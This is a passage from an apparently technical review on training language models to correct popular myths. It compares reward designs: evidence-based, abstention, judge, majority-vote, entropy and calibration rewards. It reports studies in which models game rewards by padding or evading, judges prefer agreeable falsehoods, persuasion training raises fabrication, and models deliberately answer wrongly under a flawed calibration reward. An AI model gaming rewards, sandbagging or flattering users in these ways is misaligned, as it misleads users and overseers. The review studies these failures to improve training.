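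Ranking works only if at least one of the sampled answers is better than the others. If a model gives the truth about the brain myth 5% of the time, a set of ten independent samples has only about a 40% chance of including a true answer. If the model never gives the truth, all ten answers repeat the myth, and the scorer can only rank them by their other claims.

A developer could write the truthful answer or take it from elsewhere, but results for ordinary facts are discouraging. When Gu and colleagues built the preference pairs from another model's answers, the ANAH-v2 score was 59.4%, compared with 77.5% when they used the model's own answers. When they let the model consult a reference document for the preferred answers only, the score fell to 39.4%, below that of the untrained model, even though the document should have improved those answers. They suspect the cause was using different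 prompts for the two sides of a pair. *FLAME* found a similar drop on biographies.

These experiments involved many unfamiliar facts, and a well-known correction might give better results. They are still a good reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning. Once the model gives the correction in some of its own samples, ranking its samples by factuality can make the correction more frequent.

### Reinforcement learning with retrieved evidence

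DPO usually trains on answers collected once, at the start. Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes. The main studies of factuality use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one, usually

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

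where r_i is the answer's reward. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable. When every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied this to long answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Their software extracts the claims in an answer, searches the web for evidence, and counts the total claims T and the supported claims F. The reward is

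F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR,

where R is 1 if a judge model finds the answer better than one from the starting model, and 0 if not. The three terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance. These are averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o as the judge in the last column:

| Training | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
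| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Accuracy reward only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO was about as accurate as the final method, but its answers were much less useful. Rewarding accuracy and detail gave the best factual scores but the least useful answers, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying it had few details, and listing facts about immigration law.

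Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen3 8B with this reward lowered the share of false claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. DPO lowered it to 53.4%, and a graded reward based on supported claims lowered it to 40.6%. The simpler reward also barely changed the model's win rate on a general test of instruction following (54.7% to 53.9%), while the graded reward lowered it to 42.2%.

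*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results for graded and all-or-nothing rewards, using a score that combines accuracy and the number of supported claims. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward, but Qwen3 8B stayed between 65 and 66 and Qwen3 4B fell slightly. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of reward. The team's own method, which trains the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to answer from the reliable steps, brought Llama to 71.8 and Qwen3 8B to 69.1.

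Other designs change what gets checked or when. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes rewarding each sentence of reasoning that the evidence supports, as well as a correct final answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts and a truthfulness-scoring model in advance to avoid searching during training. The checklist draws on verified facts that the starting model had already expressed, so it would probably lack the correction to a myth the model always repeats.

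### What "I don't know" earns

For short answers, the reward for abstaining largely determines what the model learns. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They judge correctness against known reference answers. In half of their tests, the model could also consult retrieved documents. The table compares the rewards for a reply that makes a single claim or abstains. For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, it includes only the accuracy term.

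| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Always |
| Binary retrieval reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never more than abstaining |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | When the chance of being right is above 50% |
| *TruthRL*, binary version | 1 | −1 | −1 | Always |

The last column follows from expected values. If p is the chance of being right, answering under *TruthRL* has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is above 0 when p is above one half.

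Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested only long answers. Their accuracy term gives an admission of ignorance the same score as an answer in which every claim is false. This rewards a model like the one asked about Leon Wildes for following its admission with facts about something else.

With the binary retrieval reward, a model could get a perfect score by never answering. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this, and when Chen, Asai and colleagues made it too weak, the model produced short, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55% of the trivia questions in PopQA, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to guess, its accuracy was unchanged at about 20%, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

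Across four sets of questions without retrieved documents, *TruthRL* reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. The binary version raised correct answers to 36.7% but wrong ones to 63.3%, because the model almost stopped abstaining. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on one test with retrieved documents. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 increased abstentions from 15% to 24% and then 34% of questions, and reduced wrong answers from 27% to 19% and then 16%.

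These rewards work better when the model lacks a fact than when it has learned a myth. If some of the sampled answers repeat the myth and the rest abstain, *TruthRL* makes abstaining more common, and the user still doesn't get the correction. The model learns the truth only if at least one sample states it.

### Saying less

A model can also raise its factual score by leaving claims out. Mask-DPO halved the false claims in biographies, from 31.6 to 15.2, but the correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. With the binary retrieval reward, Qwen3 8B went from 30.0 claims per biography to 13.6, while its correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6).

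Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured the trade-off directly. For each question, they listed the points a good answer should cover. They then trained models with a reward of 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise, or with a mixed reward:

0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage of the list + 0.1 × relevance

| Model | Reward | Answers with full support | Coverage score | Claims per answer |
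|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | None | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Mixed | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama 8B trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding support alone more than doubled its share of fully supported answers but cut coverage by more than half. The mixed reward kept both above their starting levels but lost much of the gain in support. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite problem, with only 9.7% of Qwen's answers fully supported. This fits *FLAME*'s warning that ordinary preference rewards, which favour long and detailed answers, can encourage false claims.

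*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, reports that a simple penalty on the share of false claims gives the model an incentive to game it. The developers instead weight the claims and adjust the penalty's strength according to how well the answer does on the medical task.

Saying less is a particular risk with myths, because the easiest way to avoid a false claim about knuckle cracking is to avoid the subject. One possible remedy, which Wang, Yang and colleagues didn't test, is to add the correction for each myth to their checklist as a required point, such as "explains that people who crack their knuckles get arthritis about as often as others". An evasive answer would then lose marks even if everything in it were true.

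### Sources that repeat the myth

The quality of a reference-based reward depends on its source. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs relevant, high-quality reference texts, and Wei and colleagues note that retrieved documents can themselves be false. Wikipedia is a fairly safe choice for well-known myths, but the open web is riskier because many pages repeat them.

The risk depends on how the reward uses the pages. Suppose a search about knuckle cracking returns only pages that repeat the myth that it causes arthritis. A reward for supported claims then favours the myth, and so does a reward for avoiding contradictions, because the correction contradicts the pages. If the pages don't discuss arthritis, the myth earns nothing from a reward for support but passes a check for contradictions. If some pages repeat the myth and others correct it, both answers would fail a strict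 check for contradictions, and only an evasive answer would earn the reward. These cases follow from the definitions of the rewards, and the studies didn't test the rewards on myths.

The search query can also bias the evidence. To save time, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten pages for each prompt before training, using a reference response as the query. The prompts came from a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models, so a model presumably wrote the reference responses. If a response contained a myth, the search would tend to find pages that agree with it. A neutral query, such as "does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis", is safer. For a known list of myths, choosing the evidence by hand is safer still.

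### Judges that prefer a persuasive falsehood

Many developers rank answers by human judgement, or with a preference model trained to predict it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how well this works on 266 misconceptions, about half of them from TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health fads. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The preference model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, then scored three kinds of reply:

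- a bare correction, with no reasons
- a correction that explained why the user was wrong
- a convincing reply that agreed with the user, which was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model

The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time, probably in part because the bare corrections gave no reasons. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues had ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, so the scores were least reliable for the misconceptions the model was most likely to accept, which are the ones that most need correcting.

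People had the same difficulty, though to a lesser extent. Five crowd-workers without internet access judged each pair, and none of them was the user who had stated the misconception. They generally preferred the explained correction to the false reply but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. More ratings of this kind would not necessarily fix the problem.

These errors affect which answers the preference model ranks highest. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 agreeable replies to each misconception and used the preference model to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies still agreed with the user. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, so the preference model often chose a reply that agreed with the user when a truthful one was available. It did somewhat better when the conversation it scored began with the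 user asking for truthful answers.

The preference model is now old, and newer ones may judge these replies better. But later studies, mostly on subjects other than misconceptions, suggest that the weakness hasn't gone away:

- Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with a judge model that rated overall quality from 0 to 10. The share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.
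- In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), language models accepted a rebuttal more often when it contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. They did resist more when their original answer had been right.
- In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), GPT-4o rated pairs of responses that reached the same answer. It gave the higher rating to the one that misrepresented its own reasoning 63 to 71% of the time.
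- *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations in which a person or a language model argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes false. Early flattery strongly predicted whether the persuader succeeded.

Training directly for persuasion makes the problem much worse. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small Qwen3 models only for changing a listener's belief. When the listener was stubborn, the models' fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Rewarding whatever answer raters find convincing creates a weaker version of the same incentive.

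A developer can test a judge with little effort before using it. For each myth, they can write a correction with an explanation and a persuasive defence, similar in length and tone, and count how often the judge ranks the defence higher. If that happens often, the judge should at least be given a verified reference answer when it scores the replies. The test should also include true claims that sound like myths, to detect a judge that always rewards debunking.

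## Why rewards from the model's own confidence entrench confident errors

Rewards based on the model's own confidence don't need a source or a judge, and they can bring large early gains in mathematics. But they make the model more likely to give whatever answer it already favours, so when that answer is a myth, training reinforces it.

These rewards come in two kinds. For majority-vote rewards, the model answers each question several times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct, even if it has far fewer than half the votes. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Certainty rewards are based on the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, and are higher when the model puts most of its probability on a few options.

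### How a majority vote sharpens an answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what a majority vote does to a model. They start from the usual objective in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where, as in DPO, β sets how closely training holds the model π to the reference model π_ref. This objective has an exact solution:

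π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With a majority vote, the formula multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and then rescales. If the majority answer had probability p before the update, its new probability is

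p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In other words, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Whether the answer is true doesn't enter into it. With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time, which gives these results for three invented starting points:

| Most common answer | At the start | After one full update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
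| A myth the model leans towards | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| A myth the model states confidently | 95% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| The truth, by a narrow lead | 55% | 77% | 90% | 96% |

The last row shows why these rewards are attractive. A model that gives the truth about knuckle cracking 55% of the time ends up almost always giving it, without anyone looking up the answer. In the first row, where the model favors a false answer, the same arithmetic cuts the combined probability of all other answers, including the truth, from 40% to 3%.

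Each update in the table uses the model from the previous round as its reference. If the reference were instead the frozen starting model, as in many methods, the probability of the myth in the first row would stop rising at 80%. But this limit helps only when β is large. With β = 0.1, the myth's odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000, and its probability would stop rising at 99.997%.

Real training takes a partial step each round, so He and colleagues also prove a theorem about repeated partial steps. It assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout and that each step covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The probability of the majority answer then converges to 1. If every step is a full update, the probability left for other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, or about 0.37 when β = 1. In the final model,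 the lines of reasoning that lead to the majority answer keep their original proportions.

He and colleagues checked this on four mathematics problems, drawing 1,024 samples per step. At the start, the most common answer to each problem had 7 to 15% of the votes. After 50 steps, that same answer had 98.5 to 99.8% and had stayed in the lead throughout.

Normal training draws far fewer samples, so the first assumption can fail when the vote is close. If the model has a 55% chance of giving the true answer about knuckle cracking and answers eight times, the myth wins the vote about 26% of the time and ties about 26% of the time. A few unlucky votes early in training could therefore make the model favor the myth.

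When the model is confident in a myth, the truth almost never wins the majority by chance. If the model states the brain myth 95% of the time, all eight answers agree in about two-thirds of groups, and those groups provide no training signal under GRPO. In nearly all the remaining groups, the myth is the majority answer, so training lowers the probability of the truth. A reference-based reward would raise that probability using the same groups.

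### Early gains, then collapse

Certainty rewards look different but behave similarly. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward a response for low average entropy across its tokens:

reward = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v),

where T is the number of tokens and p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t. The reward is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the model is certain of every token.

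This reward raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 11.0% to 27.0% on a harder competition, and from 31.1% to 36.5% on graduate-level science questions. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the model on the test questions, without the answers, for every benchmark except an easy one. Some of the gain came from learning to present answers in the required format, since a reward for format alone raised the three scores to 77.4%, 15.6% and 33.8%.

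Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can "fail catastrophically" when a model is confidently wrong, and that deploying it without safeguards could be dangerous. They report that confidence tracked accuracy overall in their experiments, but a model that is well calibrated overall can still make confident errors about myths.

The gains also fade with longer training. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among the model's own answers. At first, the model matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, which means its answers increasingly agreed on wrong results. They tried five self-confidence rewards and tuned four training settings for each. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after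 about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Two entropy rewards led to repetition, since a model assigns high probability to repeating text it has just written. The bias towards short answers could be a particular problem for myths, because "we use 10% of our brains" takes fewer words than a correction with evidence.

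To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues then trained the same model on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each, using an entropy reward rather than a vote. On 22 of the problems, training made the model more confident in its most likely answer without changing whether that answer was right. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's default answer was wrong.

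Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the collapse to wrong majority answers. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using true answers, all majority answers, or only the correct majority answers. Training on all majority answers brought a short improvement and then a rapid decline. The majority answers became less accurate before the sharp drop, so each round of training supplied worse labels for the next. Training was stable when the wrong answers were removed, though this also removed many of the harder problems, which may have contributed to the stability. The filtering required the true answers, so it explains the collapse but is not an easy way to prevent it.

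How soon a model collapses depends heavily on its earlier training. In He and colleagues' experiments, the raw Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40, while a small Qwen model that had already been trained to reason kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar split when they trained models on only eight mathematics problems with rewards based on true answers. Llama 3.2 3B reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. They conclude that models whose reward quickly reaches its ceiling tend to memorise, while those whose reward climbs slowly learn something general. If a model repeats a myth 95% of the time, a reward based on majority vote starts close to that ceiling.

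### Wrong votes that still help

The formulas treat each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one question can therefore change the answers to others, sometimes for the better.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B separately on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on two other problems. These were the two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confident responses to them were already mostly correct. The result shows that sharpening spreads between problems and helps where the model's confident responses are correct. It doesn't suggest that sharpening would help with a problem where the model is confident in a wrong answer.

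Researchers also trained the model on 32 problems for which the most common of its 64 answers was wrong. Its scores on two competitions still rose, but its answers to each training problem soon converged on a wrong one. A developer who trained a model on 32 myths in this way might improve its mathematics scores while making it more confident in the myths.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why wrong votes often do little damage. Training adds up the updates from many questions and applies them in one step. In a typical batch, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore matters little unless wrong votes on many questions push the model in the same direction.

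They measure this by comparing the majority-vote update with the update that true answers would give. The part of the majority-vote update that points somewhere else has relative size R:

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong vote. The typical size is s_e for the errors and s_g for the true signals. ρ_e measures how far the errors on different questions point the same way, and ρ_g measures this for the true signals.

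Suppose that 30% of the votes are wrong, the errors and true signals are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to one of the values that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), they average out as the batch grows, and R falls from 0.22 with 256 questions to 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the true signals (ρ_e = 0.02), the same increase in batch size lowers R only from 0.35 to 0.30, because more data doesn't average out shared errors.

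The measurements on Qwen3 1.7B fit this. In the table, 1 means a reward pushes the model in the same direction as true answers, and −1 means the opposite. Sampling error can take the estimates slightly above 1.

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Agreement with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, with rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, with rewards flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
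| True answers, with more rewards flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Randomly flipping a fifth of the rewards did not measurably harm the direction, but flipping the same number by a consistent rule that penalised long correct responses and rewarded short wrong ones ruined it.

Majority-vote training also repaired some wrong answers. Before training, Qwen3 4B's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems that were not in its training data. After 20 steps, the most common answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance alone would produce. Across all 500 problems in the set, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

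Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail on "widely held misconceptions" and on questions that training revisits many times, but they didn't test either prediction. Their training runs were short and used a single Qwen model, and Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards.

### When many questions collapse together

A small training set seems to prevent performance from collapsing. When He and colleagues trained on 32 or 128 mathematics problems, performance stayed stable for 600 steps, but it collapsed when they used 512 or more problems.

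Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Imagine N questions with two possible answers each. The model's preference on question i is z_i = u_i + λv, where u_i affects only that question, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. A general preference for the answer "false" would be an example of v. Under majority voting, the preferences change on average at the rate

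dz_i/dt = (η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² × (average of F over all questions),

where η is the learning rate. When the model gives three answers per question and favours one of the two with probability p, the pull towards that answer is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The first term makes the model more confident on each question separately. It weakens as N grows, because each question gets a smaller share of the training, but the second term doesn't. If the answers start out balanced, the shared pulls cancel, but random variation in sampling soon creates a small imbalance. This imbalance grows as long as the favoured answer has a probability below about 79% on most questions. With many questions, the model stays below that level for longer, and the imbalance can grow until the model gives every question the same answer.

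Ding derives an approximate threshold:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance, and G measures how unsure the model is at the start. G falls to zero when the favoured answers reach 79%, so in this model a confident population never collapses. In one set of simulations the threshold was about 536 questions, but it ranged from 60 to 5,750 as the strength of the shared effect changed.

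A small Transformer that compared sums of digits behaved similarly. It collapsed more often with more training questions, and never collapsed when Ding removed the shared direction from its design. The theory was much less reliable at predicting which runs would fail. One network that was safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test pretrained language models.

If the theory holds, avoiding collapse doesn't protect against entrenched errors. A model that states the brain myth 95% of the time is well outside the unstable range, so the myth would grow stronger without any general breakdown that the developer would notice. The theory also implies that true-or-false questions are a risky format for self-confidence rewards, because every question shares the same two labels. A model trained this way on a large set of uncertain claims could end up calling all of them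 false.

### Why misconceptions are a hard case

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, with some from science questions, logic puzzles and sums of digits. The closest evidence on factual answers comes from Tian and colleagues, who found that ranking by confidence increased Llama 1's errors on medical questions. Applying these results to myths requires several steps of inference.

When a model struggles with a math problem, its wrong answers often differ from one attempt to the next, so the correct answer can win the vote with a small share. Wrong answers about myths are mostly the same, because the same myth appears repeatedly in the training text. The myth therefore wins the vote whenever the model gives it more often than the truth.

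The text that makes a myth common also raises the model's confidence in it, so certainty rewards don't provide an independent check. Some methods count votes across several wordings of a question, which exposes guesses that depend on the phrasing. This doesn't help much with myths, because Lin and colleagues found that rewording the TruthfulQA questions changed scores little.

Adding votes from other models should help with ordinary errors, which two models seldom share. It would probably help less with popular myths, because models trained on the same false claim can all vote for it.

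The repairs that Wilson and colleagues saw may not carry over to factual questions either. In mathematics, practising a method on one problem can help the model correct its answer to another, but practising questions about capitals or chemistry doesn't teach it how much of the brain people use. At best, this training might strengthen a general habit of accuracy and bring out corrections the model has already learned.

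Errors on myths might also be correlated across questions. The brain myth and the knuckle myth are about different things, but rewarding both teaches the model to prefer the familiar claim over the correction, and rewarding its answers to loaded questions teaches it to accept what the user assumes. If those tendencies form shared directions in the weights, larger batches won't average them out. This is the least certain step, but it would be fairly easy to check by measuring ρ_e on a few hundred questions where the model's majority answer is a myth.

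Recent models reject most popular myths when asked about them directly, so rewarding a majority vote among the model's own answers to those questions would mostly reinforce the truth. But when a request assumes a myth is true, like the teachers' questions in Richter and colleagues' study, a vote would often reward going along with the myth. The same reward could therefore improve a model's answers to direct questions about learning styles while making it more likely to help a teacher plan lessons around them.

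### Rewarding calibration

A calibration reward sounds similar to a confidence reward but works quite differently. The model gives an answer and states its confidence c, and the reward depends on both c and whether the answer is right. One version, based on a measure called the Brier score, pays

1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

A model that states the brain myth with 95% confidence gets a reward of −0.90. If it states the myth with 10% confidence, it gets −0.01, and if it states the truth with 95% confidence, it gets almost 1. When the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest if it reports a confidence of c = p, which gives p². The reward therefore favors accurate confidence, and it increases as the model becomes more likely to be right.

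Small changes to the formula can remove this property. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that some calibration rewards encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the penalties double, to 1 − 2(1 − c)² and −2c², an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model gets more reward by deliberately failing every question it would probably get wrong.

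This happened in practice, though not on every dataset. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 3B after training with each of four rewards. The question-answering set contains questions about source texts, some of which Tan and colleagues had removed.

| Reward | Question answering, easy | Question answering, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 95.4% |
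| Correctness with the standard penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 95.3% |
| Correctness with the doubled penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| Calibration only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about half its accuracy on the hard questions and stopped attempting DeepMath problems. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With no reward for correctness, it stopped giving correct answers on any dataset, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated.

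Tan and colleagues give the general conditions for avoiding this. Call the reward f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. The slopes must satisfy

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0,

which makes the honest confidence the best one to report. As c approaches zero, a right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one. The doubled penalty fails this last condition, because a right answer with no confidence gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0.

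These rewards still require true reference answers, because each formula depends on whether the model's answer is right. If the reference answer repeats the myth, a calibration reward trains the model to state the myth confidently. Even with a correct reference, a model that never gives the true answer can at best learn to state the myth with low confidence, which warns the user but doesn't provide the correction.

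### Safeguards and their costs

Adding true answers for part of the training data works well in mathematics, but only if the developer chooses the right part. Wang and colleagues measure the value of checking a question by how much the true answer would change the training signal, calculated as the distance between a group's GRPO advantages under the true answer and under the majority answer. If seven of eight answers state the brain myth and one gives the truth, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and the distance is at its maximum. If all eight state the myth, every advantage is zero in both cases, so checking the question changes nothing.

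This distance requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, uses two small classifiers to estimate it beforehand. One picks out majority answers that are probably right, which training uses without a check. The other ranks the rest by how useful a true answer would be. The developer supplies true answers for the top of that list, up to 20% of all questions, and training skips the others. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

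| Model | Untrained | Majority vote only | True answers for a random 20% | CARE | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Checking a random fifth of the questions barely helped, because the unchecked wrong votes stayed in the data. CARE closed most of the remaining gap in the smallest and largest models and about half of it in the other. A set of 17,000 problems still requires about 3,400 true answers.

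CARE could easily miss myths, however. The first classifier judges reliability partly by how much the model's answers agree, and they agree almost completely when the model is confident in a myth. The classifier may therefore label the myth reliable, and training would then reinforce it unchecked. The classifier also uses the model's internal activations, which might contain some sign of the error, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and logic.

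Training on fewer questions or stopping early takes fewer resources, but both give up some of the benefit and neither corrects a misconception. Early stopping also needs a labelled test set, and scores on a set of mathematics problems could improve steadily while the model's misconceptions become more entrenched. Ding tested another remedy, a bonus for keeping answers varied across questions. The bonus stopped the small Transformer from giving one answer to everything, but the model then settled on a balanced pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

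Another approach is to have the model check its own answers. He et al. trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded them according to their own judgements of whether their solutions were correct. This worked much better than an entropy reward. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that it judged correct, but they later recovered. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

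The method relies on checking an answer being easier than finding one. For example, adding up a proposed combination of numbers is easy, even when finding a combination that reaches a target is hard. But checking the claim that people use only 10% of their brains takes the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model that has learned the myth will rate it as correct.

The safest approach is to keep questions about known myths, including requests that assume the myths are true, out of any training that uses self-confidence rewards. The developer can score those questions against reference answers and use majority votes for mathematics, where they have worked better. This doesn't catch myths that nobody has listed, so it also makes sense to have someone check a sample of the factual questions on which the model's answers agree most. For 500 known myths, the main work is writing 500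 reference answers, which the developer needs anyway to test the trained model.

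## Whether corrections carry over to unseen misconceptions

No training set can list every myth, so corrections are far more useful if they also change a model's answers about myths it never trained on. In the best-known experiment, training on part of TruthfulQA raised the share of truthful answers to the remaining questions from 39% to 74%. On misconceptions from another source, the gain was only about five points, which could be due to chance. The training seems to have taught the model a way of answering that draws out corrections it had already learned, along with some habits that happen to raise its score on the test.

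### Four kinds of transfer

A corrected model might handle new wordings of a myth it trained on, new myths in the same field, myths in new fields, or new tasks such as writing long answers. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others, and each needs its own kind of test.

| Transfer to | Example of training | Example of test | What a fair test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wordings | A direct question about knuckle cracking | A request that assumes it causes arthritis | Whole styles of question kept out of training |
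| New myths in the same field | Knuckle cracking and arthritis | Wet hair and colds | Every question about a test myth kept out, in all wordings |
| New fields | Health myths | Legal myths | Whole fields kept out, and a score for each field before training |
| New tasks | Short answers | A lesson plan | No training examples of the task, and a count of true claims as well as false ones |

A random split of the questions often isn't strict enough. If a dataset has two questions about the same myth and 80% of the questions go into training, then when one of the two is in the test set, there is an 80% chance that the other is in the training set, and a good score could come from memory. Without scores from before training, Raza and colleagues' health-only experiment also couldn't show how much had transferred to politics.

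Every test needs a comparison model trained on the same amount of ordinary question answering, because practice with the format can raise scores by itself. The test also needs some true claims, to detect whether the model rejects every claim.

### Training on most of TruthfulQA

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant based on Meta's first Llama model. They trained it on truthful answers to a random 80% of TruthfulQA's questions and tested it on the other 164. For comparison, they trained one copy on false answers to the same questions, and others on equally large samples from TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MS MARCO (web search questions).

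They also tested on misconceptions from BIG-bench, a separate large collection of tests for language models. They rewrote these misconceptions as questions and removed those that resembled TruthfulQA questions, which left 83. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, with 95% confidence intervals.

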